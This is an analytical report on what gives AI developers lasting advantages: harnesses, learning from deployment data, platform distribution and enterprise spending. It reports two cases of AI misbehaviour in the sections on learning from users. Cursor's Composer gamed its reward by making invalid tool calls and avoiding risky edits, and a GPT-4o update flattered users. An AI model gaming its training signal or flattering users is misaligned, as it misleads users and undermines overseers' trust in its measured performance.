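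Developers could instead restrict what outside harnesses can do. OpenAI doesn't reveal its models' full reasoning, so an outside harness must use OpenAI's service to carry that reasoning from one step to the next. If OpenAI reserved this feature for Codex, competing harnesses would get much worse results from the same model on tasks like the ARC games. At present it has good commercial reasons not to. It recommends the feature to outside programmers, and its announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes the makers of Devin, a competing coding agent, who were adding the model to their harness on the day of its release. OpenAI also improved Codex that day, and it reports that the new model and harness together complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. It doesn't report how much of the gain came from each.

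Private tools and connections are harder to copy than code. The agent that repairs the billing software would do much better with access to the company's customer records, its internal tests and the employee who approves changes. A rival could install the same harness in an afternoon, but it would still need the company's permission, a security review and weeks of engineering to connect the harness to all of these. None of the studies above measures how much such access improves results. Liu and Han, for instance, blocked all network access except to the model, to stop agents from downloading the answers. The jump from 19.1 to 73.4 percent after engineers completed one harness's connection to a benchmark suggests that access could matter more than any difference between well-made harnesses.

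Whether that advantage belongs to the model's developer depends on the harness. If the company builds the connections into an open-source harness, it can replace Claude with GPT-6.2 Astra by changing a setting and testing the result. If the harness runs only one developer's models, the company has to redo much of the work before it can switch, so the developer can charge more or change its terms without immediately losing the customer.

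## What developers gain from data generated by use

The company that runs an agent can also record what the agent did and whether the customer kept the result. A developer may be able to use these records, called deployment data, to improve its model. If a better model attracts more users, who generate more data, a small lead in customers could grow into a large lead in quality, even between developers whose models start out equal. Companies and economists have measured the gains from such data in web search and programming tools, and found that they are mostly a few percent on common tasks and larger on rare ones.

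### From a log to a better model

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault, keeps two of its edits, deletes the third and writes "this still crashes". The record of that session goes to whoever runs the product, which may not be the model's developer. When Amazon hosts DeepSeek's model, the record starts out on Amazon's servers, so a follower that publishes its weights can have many users but little data from them. Privacy terms may also stop a developer from keeping the record, and a business contract may forbid training on it.

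A developer that is allowed to use usage records has to remove private details and decide what the records mean. When a programmer deletes an edit, the edit may have been wrong, or the programmer may have changed plans. Success is even less clear when someone asks for career advice, since the outcome may take years and the developer may never learn of it.

Once the record is labelled, the developer can use it to test every new model and as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's responses and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Any error in the label then affects the model's behavior.

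Finally, the improvement must attract users, which it may not do if they hardly notice it. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) paid Google users to try Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. This lowered Bing's share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the margin of error included both no effect and a loss of 9 points.

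### Which records are hard to replace

Some kinds of deployment data are much easier to buy or simulate than others.

| Kind of data | What a developer can learn | Main weakness | Can a follower replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether users liked an answer | Users may like wrong or flattering answers | Mostly, with paid raters |
| Edits accepted or rejected | Whether a suggestion was useful at that moment | A rejection can have many causes | Partly, with automatic graders |
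| Full records of agent tasks | Which steps led to success or failure | Often long, confidential and without a clear outcome | Partly, with simulated tasks |
| Failures in unusual settings | Where the model breaks down | Each one is rare | Hardly, because nobody knows what to simulate |

Agent records are hard to replace because they include people's reactions to the agent. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model partly in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. Simulating the computer still takes care. Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the copy must very closely match a user's machine, because a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake one.

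A large stock of ordinary data may not help either. *Is knowledge power?*, by the economists Hagiu and Wright, gives the example of x.ai, a company whose software agent arranged meetings by email. Google had huge numbers of emails and calendar entries, but x.ai's founder argued that none showed a person negotiating with an agent. Only a company that deployed such an agent could collect that data. The founder had an interest in saying so, but the point applies to any new kind of agent.

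Unusual failures matter most where mistakes have serious consequences. In Hagiu and Wright's example of driver-assistance systems, data from a moderate number of miles might be enough to reach 90 percent accuracy, but reaching 99.99 percent would take far more. Most of the economic value comes from that improvement, because drivers don't want a system that is wrong one time in ten.

### When learning from users protects a leader

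Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two companies that compete on price for the same customers. Call them a leader, L, and a follower, F. Each product has some value s without any learning from users, and gains extra value f(N) once the company has served the market for N periods. The follower wins the market if

s_F − s_L ≥ (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_L(N_L + j) − f_F(N_F + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, ...

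Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the companies give to the next period relative to the current one. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the leader's learning advantage in the current period and every later one. That advantage is how much more the leader would learn by serving all the customers from now on than the follower would by doing the same. The follower wins only if its product is better in other ways by at least that much.

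A developer that starts with less data can still win if it will eventually learn more from the same use, for instance because it has better training methods. It can sell below cost at first and recover the money later, but this requires patient investors and a rival whose price it can undercut. If both products had to be free, customers would choose the one that is better today. The strategy is therefore harder to use against a free chatbot than against an expensive coding agent.

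The shape of f matters as much as the amount of data. Suppose N is the number of tasks a developer has learned from, in millions, and compare two curves that both add 10 points of value for a leader with 100 million tasks:

fast diminishing returns: f(N) = 10 × (1 − e^(−N/5))

slow diminishing returns: f(N) = √N

| Tasks learned from | Value added, fast | Value added, slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.8 | 1.0 |
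| 10 million | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 million | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A follower with 10 million tasks is 1.4 points behind on the fast curve and 6.8 points behind on the slow one. If its product is 3 points better for other reasons, it needs 6 million tasks to catch up on the fast curve and 49 million on the slow one.

The advantage also depends on whom the learning helps. A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits, which makes the owner less likely to switch but does nothing for the next buyer. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning, and an assistant that remembers a user's preferences is another example. Across-user learning, as when each driver's data improves everyone's traffic forecast, also helps a company win new customers. A leader is best protected when it has both. Even then, Hagiu and Wright consider the effect usually weaker than an ordinary network effect, in which a product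 such as a telephone is worth more because other people have one (*Data-enabled learning*).

### Measured returns in web search

Search engines learn from clicks, and economists have estimated how much additional data improves their results. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest design of these studies. In April 2020, Cliqz, a small German search engine, answered 5,000 queries for the study at 12 levels of data, from everything it had down to 0.1 percent of that, without changing its algorithm. Human raters then scored the results for 493 of the queries, without knowing which search engine or data level had produced them.

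For popular queries, the quality of Cliqz's search results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and by then it roughly matched Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. These rare queries, each typed about once a week, made up 74 percent of the traffic.

The method may exaggerate the effect on rare queries. Cliqz cut the data by multiplying each click count by a percentage and rounding down, so a page with ten clicks kept five at the 50 percent level, but a page with one click lost it even at the 90 percent level. On the other hand, Klein and colleagues point out that a company with less data would also have had a worse algorithm, and the experiment did not account for this.

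Larger search engines gain less from usage data. *Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, followed about 18,000 fairly new queries on two large engines. The click-through rate, a rough measure of whether people found what they wanted, started at around 70 percent and rose by about 2 points over the first 1,000 clicks. The paper adds that this gain could matter more than it seems to. If a newcomer could reach 60 percent without any data and the best engines reach 70, then 2 or 3 points is 20 to 30 percent of the gap between them.

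Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate on queries it hadn't seen before from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, and would barely change the two companies' market shares. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. But the small effect is more credible because the data came from Microsoft, which has argued to regulators that a lack of data keeps competitors out of search.

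Two other studies suggest somewhat larger effects. Lei, Chen and Sen (*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*) worked with a smaller Chinese search engine that used the market leader's data as well as its own. When the engine lost the leader's data, clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6 percent, even though its algorithm could adjust to the loss.

Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that knowing more about each user also makes learning across users more efficient. In a 2019 draft, they analyzed about 80 million searches by 29 million Yahoo users in the summer of 2010. For search terms whose top result had at first satisfied only a quarter of users, that share rose by about 8 percentage points after 10,000 searches if the engine had long histories of the people searching, and by 4.8 points if it had short ones. The data were observational,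 so users with long histories may have searched for things that are easier to learn.

Language models may depend less on such data than search engines do. A search engine mostly learns which page suits a particular query, though He and colleagues found that data on related queries helps too. Training a language model changes parameters that it uses for many tasks, so fixing one mistake can improve its work on other tasks. But an agent's rare mistakes can do much more harm than a poor search result.

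### Learning from programmers

The best direct evidence for language models comes from Cursor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they trained it on what users accepted. In simplified form, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

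0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make only suggestions that have at least a 25 percent chance of being useful. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so they accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain was almost entirely in fewer interruptions. This is valuable in daily use, but a test of whether the model can solve hard problems would not measure it.

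Cursor now trains Composer, its coding agent, in a similar way. It collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on randomly chosen groups of users. The updated version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, and delays by 10.3 percent.

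A developer doesn't need many users to detect gains of this size. If 80 percent of edits survived before the change, a 2.28 percent increase would add 1.8 percentage points, and a test with about 8,000 edits in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Training requires more users. Assuming each update uses 2 billion tokens and each session produces 100,000, Cursor would need 20,000 sessions every five hours, or roughly 100,000 a day.

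The data also ages quickly. This kind of training works best on responses from the current version of the model, so each update makes older records less useful. A leader's old sessions are therefore worth less than its current users, and a follower doesn't have to match its store of old data.

Users' reactions can also teach a model to cheat. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, because discarded sessions carried no penalty. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers caught both problems and changed the rewards, but a company that watched only the score would have missed them.

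### How user feedback made ChatGPT worse

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

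OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and went ahead. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

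Collecting more ratings does not correct users' bias toward flattery. Suppose people approve of 70 percent of flattering answers and 65 percent of honest ones. With 100 ratings of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance. With a million of each, training would reliably favor flattery. More data reduces random error in the ratings, but it makes the model better at exploiting whatever people consistently misjudge. A developer with a hundred times as many ratings as its rivals gains little from them unless it has a good way to tell when users are wrong.

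### What a follower can use instead

Even at OpenAI, user feedback is only one part of training. The company first trains its models on good answers written by people or existing models, then rewards the models for correctness, safety and other qualities as well as popularity. A developer that is behind can pay experts to write such answers, and experts can explain what is wrong with a bad answer, which a thumbs-down can't. But experts can only work on problems that someone thought to give them.

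Automatic graders are another option. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant competes with Cursor's products, built a grader to judge its model's suggested edits so that the model could learn from unlabelled code. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, engineers who lacked enough real users had DeepSeek-V3.1 score code completions from 0 to 10 in place of users. Such graders are cheap, but they can consistently misjudge some outputs, and the trained model may learn to earn high scores instead of helping the programmer. A follower can also generate synthetic practice tasks, or train on a leading model's outputs and so gain some of what the leader learned from its users.

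Cursor itself relies heavily on such methods. It credits the improvement in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. A company with few users could copy at least the first two. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a coding index when those two ran at lower reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. Nobody has measured how much of that success came from Cursor's users.

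### How far behind a follower with few users would be

On common tasks, a follower probably loses at most a few percent in quality once it has enough sessions to train on, perhaps 100,000 a day. That loss is small compared with the effect of a tenfold difference in chips. A developer with only a few thousand users would have to rely on substitutes for usage data, but could still test its improvements on real people.

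Rare failures are a more serious problem, because a follower has to wait for them to happen:

days to collect k examples = k / (failure rate × tasks per day)

Suppose a developer needs 20 examples of a failure to fix it, and the leader handles 100 million tasks a day while the follower handles 1 million. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the leader has enough examples in about half an hour and the follower in two days, a delay that hardly matters. If it occurs once in 10 million tasks, the leader needs two days and the follower needs 200, by which time the leader may have released several new models.

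That delay applies when both developers serve the same mix of customers. A follower can shorten it by specializing. If a failure happens only in hospital software, a developer with 1 million hospital tasks a day will see it as often as a leader whose 100 million daily tasks include 1 million from hospitals.

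## Consumer distribution and platform ownership

A developer needs users before it can learn from them. A company that owns a phone operating system, browser, search engine or social network can offer its model to billions of people, regardless of the model's quality. Google's Gemini has grown quickly this way. But Meta and Microsoft also have wide reach, and neither has the leading assistant. ChatGPT became the most used assistant without a platform of its own. Reach brings revenue and some influence over what people read and buy, but it adds little to a developer's ability to do difficult work.

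### How a platform steers people to a model

Suppose someone with a new phone wants to move a dinner reservation. Holding down a button opens the phone maker's assistant by default, so she uses that one. Because the assistant is bundled with the phone at no extra charge, a rival has to persuade her to install something she seems to have already. The phone maker's assistant can also find the reservation in her email and check her calendar, which a rival's app can do only if the phone maker allows it.

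Apple has this control over the iPhone. Mendes (2026) explains in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that the Siri app in iOS 27 opens with Siri but lets users switch to ChatGPT. MacRumors reports in *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) that Apple's code contains a mechanism that would let Claude appear inside Siri in the same way. Apple decides whether to offer Claude there, regardless of how good Claude is.

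### Users of the main assistants

The published user numbers come from different dates and count different things.

| Assistant | Users | Period | Date | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly | November 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion | Monthly | October 2026 | Google |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly | May 2025 | Meta |
| Claude | 245 million | Monthly | May 2026 | Sensor Tower (estimate) |
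| Copilot, all versions | 150 million | Monthly | October 2025 | Microsoft |
| Doubao | About 170 million | Monthly | September 2025 | QuestMobile (estimate) |
| DeepSeek | About 145 million | Monthly | September 2025 | QuestMobile (estimate) |

The figures for Copilot and for the two Chinese assistants, ByteDance's Doubao and DeepSeek, are more than a year old and give only a rough idea of their size. Microsoft's figure for Copilot also includes tools for businesses and programmers.

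The table understates ChatGPT's lead over Gemini because it gives weekly users for ChatGPT and monthly users for Gemini, and not all monthly users use an assistant every week. Companies' own counts may also be too high. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares them with estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app. For May 2026, Sensor Tower estimated 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT and 662 million for Gemini, although Google announced 900 million that month. Anthropic publishes no total for Claude, but another firm, Similarweb, estimated that Claude's mobile app had 157 million monthly users in August, up from 9 million a year earlier.

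Growth rates are also uncertain. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said on November 2 that ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). But OpenAI had already cited 1.2 billion in late September, and in early December it still said only that it was above 1.2 billion, as DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports. Growth has probably slowed since September, unless the earlier figure included other OpenAI products.

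None of these counts measures how much people use an assistant, so someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who works with it all day. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* cites Google's largest figure, over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews. These are the summaries that Google puts above its search results, so the figure includes people who may not have chosen to use AI.

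Shares of prompts are more informative. The research firm Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven assistants fell from 70 to 50 percent between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Comscore didn't publish a margin of error.

### What people do when someone pays them to switch

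The best evidence on defaults comes from web search. Allcott and colleagues tested why so few people leave Google, as well as the effect of worse results. They recruited 2,354 desktop users, 96 percent of whom mostly used Google, and recorded their searches for two months after the first survey.

Researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted and helped them set it up. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent of the Google users accepted. When these people chose again after the two weeks, without payment, 33 percent kept Bing. That is about 19 percent of everyone who got the offer, compared with 1.2 percent in the first group. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

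A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody asked them to choose again. Of the 81 percent who accepted, 60 percent still used Bing after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. Among those who kept using it, 38 percent said they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten or were too lazy to switch back.

Defaults therefore work through belief as well as habit. People who never try an alternative don't find out that they might like it, and people often don't bother to replace a product they like less. The mechanical effort of switching hardly matters. Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing all of these frictions would raise Bing's share of the American desktop market from 11 to 24 percent, and that most people would still choose Google.

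The same forces may affect AI assistants differently. In search, the default keeps people from discovering a lesser-known rival. But over a billion people already know ChatGPT, so putting Gemini on their phones gives them an easy way to try a challenger. Benchmark parity should make this more effective, because people who notice little difference between two assistants have little reason to leave whichever is easier to reach. In the search experiment, paying Google users $1 raised Bing's share among them to 31 percent, while even $25 raised it only to 74 percent.

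The analogy has limits. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and its participants were paid survey-takers with more education and income than the average American. Assistants may also be harder to leave than search engines if they retain years of conversations.

### Gemini, Google's products and Apple

Gemini is the best evidence for the power of a platform. Its app grew from 650 million to over 1 billion monthly users in a year, and Google can promote it through Android, Chrome and Search. But Google already owned all three when it launched Gemini's predecessor, Bard, in March 2023, and Bard didn't become the leading assistant. Something else must have changed, most likely the quality of the model and how prominently Google displayed it. The platform seems to have multiplied the appeal of a good model, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

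Apple's deal with Google shows more clearly who has the advantage when several developers have good models. Google (2026) announced jointly with Apple in January that the next generation of Apple's own models is based on Gemini and helps power Siri. TechBriefly's *Apple chose Google Gemini for Siri* (2026) says that Apple had also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, that the deal is not exclusive, and that Apple will reportedly pay about $1 billion.

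Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year, mainly to remain the default search engine on Apple's devices. Even if the $1 billion is also an annual fee, Google pays 20 times as much for access to Apple's users as Apple pays for Google's model. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, since search brings in advertising revenue immediately. Still, the owner of the platform has more bargaining power when models are nearly equal. Apple could choose among three suppliers of good models, while a supplier that wants to reach iPhone owners through Siri has to deal with Apple.

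Model quality still mattered, since Apple said it chose Google's technology as the most capable foundation. But Apple kept most of what makes distribution valuable. The models run on Apple's devices and its private cloud, under the Siri name, so Google gains a customer but no direct relationship with Siri's users. If Apple later replaced Google's models with a good enough model of its own, those users might not notice.

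### Meta, Microsoft and ChatGPT

Meta's apps, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, have 3.64 billion daily users. A button in WhatsApp can get people to try an assistant, but it doesn't make them rely on it. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users 20 months after its launch, in less than half the time ChatGPT took to reach a billion weekly users, but Meta has not updated the total since. Its new personal agent, Muse, launched in August 2026 and had just over 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. That is a decent start for two months in two countries, but it is tiny compared with Meta's audience.

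The quality of Meta's models could explain part of this. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called the model released with Muse the company's first frontier model, so until then Meta had reach but no model as good as the leaders'. Weak results under those conditions are not evidence that reach is useless to a developer with benchmark parity.

Microsoft's experience fits less well with the view that owning a platform wins users. It owns Windows, and its Copilot assistant has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, giving it much the same technology as ChatGPT. Yet Copilot had 150 million monthly users in October 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT, even with business tools included. One reason may be that Microsoft owns no major phone operating system. Another may be that most people had already tried ChatGPT, so they had less to learn from a default assistant on their computer than Google's users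 had to learn from Bing.

ChatGPT shows that a developer can reach a billion people without owning a platform, but it had a head start that no follower can repeat. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reports that OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It did not reach that number until August 2026, when its share of American prompts was falling. OpenAI also depends on Apple and Google to reach the many people who use ChatGPT on their phones.

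### What American courts require of Google

In August 2024, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default. The remedies also cover AI. According to the Department of Justice, Google may not sign exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It also may not:

- license its other apps only to companies that install or promote one of these four products
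- pay a company for placing one Google app on the condition that it also places another
- make payments depend on keeping one of these products in place for more than a year
- forbid a partner to offer rival search engines, browsers or AI products

Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* explains that phone makers can also choose different defaults for each device and point of access, such as a browser or a voice assistant. Google must share some search data with qualified competitors, though Allcott and colleagues' results suggest this will barely change market shares. The restrictions last six years, and Google had until mid-2026 to comply with most of them, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

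Google keeps Chrome and Android, and may still pay for default placement under contracts of up to a year. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) argues that these payments now help Google dominate AI as they helped it dominate search. The Siri deal, which the group cites, is weak evidence for this because Apple pays Google for Gemini. But the group is right that the ruling leaves Google's main advantage intact. Rivals can bid for default placement every year, but they have to outbid a company that took in $63.35 billion from search and related services in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

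The appeals court could still change the rules. Government enforcers want it to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants it to overturn the monopoly ruling, or at least the requirements to share data and search results. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's argument that browser makers chose a single default because it was better for their users. Both sides have asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

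### What a billion users are worth

Developers can spend the revenue from consumer reach on chips, but so far more of it comes from older products than from assistants. Google's advertising business can support Gemini for years, while OpenAI has to earn or raise what it spends. More than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in 12, pay for it. The rest use inference compute that OpenAI could otherwise put into research.

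Influence is harder to measure, but *An engine not a camera* (2024) tested how much power a search engine has over what people click. Its browser extension quietly reordered results on Google and Bing, and the new order affected which links people chose. An assistant could have a stronger effect, because it often gives one answer instead of ten links. Assistants also handle many of the same questions. Fry puts ChatGPT's volume of search-type queries, on subjects such as health and finance, at about a fifth of Google's, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*. An agent that makes purchases for its users, as Google plans to offer in Search, may also choose the seller.

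But the search experiment measured clicks, not beliefs, so it can't show how far an assistant could change someone's politics. A small effect could still matter at this scale. If an assistant with a billion weekly users changed one purchase a week for 1 percent of them, it would redirect 10 million purchases a week. Users might notice crude manipulation and leave. OpenAI began withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, though subtler changes could go unnoticed for much longer.

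Reach can help a company politically, but it also attracts opponents. A government would hesitate to shut down a service that much of its population uses every day, and the service's owner can address all of them directly. In the search case, however, 49 states joined the federal government in seeking remedies against Google, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health.

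None of this helps much with difficult work. In May, Claude ranked near the top of the benchmarks with less than a quarter of ChatGPT's monthly users. Most people who use a leading developer's assistant may not be using its best model. Since October 9, free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they could use before. Consumers must pay to use Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI. Gemini's billion users give Google a large audience, but not all of them use a frontier model.

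## Integration into companies and national economies

Companies use AI for more demanding work than most consumers do, and they divide their spending among developers much less evenly than benchmark scores would suggest. Google roughly matches Anthropic on benchmarks, but it received only 9 percent of company spending on model access, compared with Anthropic's 55 percent, according to a November 2026 survey. A share as large as Anthropic's matters less than it seems to, because many companies pay two developers at once and AI has so far added little to the output of whole economies.

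### Which developers companies pay

The survey is Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the yearly report of an American venture capital firm. It measures spending through APIs, which let a company's own software send work to a model. It leaves out chatbot subscriptions and office software, which is how many companies get Gemini. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and, on its own website, congratulates the company on going public.

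Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed technology chiefs at 100 very large companies. OpenAI had 56 percent of their spending on models, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, compared with 27 percent in Menlo's survey at about the same time. Each survey's results favor the company its sponsor invested in, but the samples also differ. Menlo's mid-2025 survey asked 150 people at companies and startups that were building AI applications, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). Both results could be accurate if OpenAI led among large corporations and trailed among software builders.

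Payment records don't depend on managers' memories. Ramp, a corporate card provider, publishes the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports the October 2026 figures.

| Source | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMARKETER, late 2025 | Share of large companies' spending on models | not given | 56% | not given |
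| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Share of API spending | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | Share of API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of businesses that pay the developer | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |

Ramp's customers are mostly American, and its index measures whether companies pay for AI, not how much they spend, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out. The index also misses free tools and anything a company buys outside Ramp. Still, Ramp's data and Menlo's newest survey both put Anthropic ahead, and Ramp has no obvious reason to favor it. Anthropic's lead is therefore probably real, at least in the United States, but its size is uncertain.

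### Chinese models: heavy use, little money

Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Tunguz, an investor, calculates that open-weight models generate 69 percent of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open or closed.

Open models look marginal in other American data. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites Ramp data in which fewer than 6 percent of businesses use platforms associated with open models. A March poll found a similarly low share among consumers who use AI.

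The two kinds of data are biased in opposite directions. OpenRouter attracts heavy users who want to compare models, while companies content with Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, so their use doesn't appear there. Ramp's data can miss companies that download a Chinese model and run it on rented chips, because they pay a cloud company and the payment may not look like AI spending. The House Homeland Security Committee report finds that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributes their popularity to low cost, easy customization and near-frontier performance.

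Menlo's estimate is between these extremes: open models have 19 percent of business use but only 4 percent of spending. Closed models must then cost, per unit of use,

(96 / 81) / (4 / 19) ≈ 5.6

times as much as open ones. This agrees roughly with a study by the think tank RAND, which found that Chinese models cost a quarter to a fifth as much as American ones of similar ability, according to Huxiu's *兰德报告揭秘中美AI产业* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore win a fifth of the work and still earn too little from it to buy many chips.

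Individual Chinese developers also don't keep their position for long, so even if the world came to rely on Chinese models, it might not rely on any one company. Tunguz describes DeepSeek's early lead passing to MiniMax and Moonshot, and later to models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. Gul reports that Xiaomi reached nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's volume within 12 months, and that the food-delivery company Meituan entered the top three in the month it released LongCat 2.0.

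Low prices matter less to ordinary users outside China. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study of chatbot use worldwide, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) point out that most people use free versions, so they never see the difference in price. Wang and Siler-Evans also doubt that China's more active AI diplomacy affects these users' choices, though it may help with government partnerships and large corporate deals.

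### Gross and net revenue

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of it from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. This figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's because developers sell partly through cloud companies and can count those sales in two ways.

Suppose a bank pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, and Amazon keeps $30. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $30 expense if it reports gross, or $70 of revenue if it reports net. Its profit is the same either way. American accounting rules allow the gross method when the developer controls the service before the customer receives it, but companies can disagree about who controls it.

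How a developer counts sales through partners can greatly change its reported revenue. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at $70 billion a year. Axios reported in October that the true rate was $20 billion lower. Sources said the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If two developers had identical sales but only one counted them this way, that developer could appear 40 percent larger.

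### What it costs to change models

Suppose an insurer has built an agent on Claude that reads claims and drafts decisions, and now wants to switch it to GPT-6.2 Astra. An interface that gives access to many models makes only some parts of the switch easier.

| Part of the cost | What the insurer has to do | Does a shared interface help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Rewrite instructions that suited Claude, then check the new model on old claims | A little, because it can send the same claim to both models |
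| Tool connections | Reconnect the claims database and payment system | Mostly |
| Security approval | Check how the new supplier stores and uses customers' data | Only if the insurer has approved the supplier in advance |
| Contracts | Use up or write off spending it has already promised | No |
| Staff habits | Learn which mistakes the new model tends to make | No |

OpenRouter is one such interface. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* explains that a developer connects an application once and can then change models without rewriting it, for a fee of about 5 percent. DeepSeek has also made its API compatible with software written for OpenAI's.

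Small improvements often don't justify switching suppliers. If the insurer spends $1 million a year on Claude and a rival is 30 percent cheaper, a switch that costs $200,000 takes eight months to pay for itself. By then Anthropic may have cut its price or released a better model, so the insurer could sensibly stay with Claude. If the insurer has already approved both suppliers and has one set of tests for both, switching might cost $20,000, which it would recover in less than a month.

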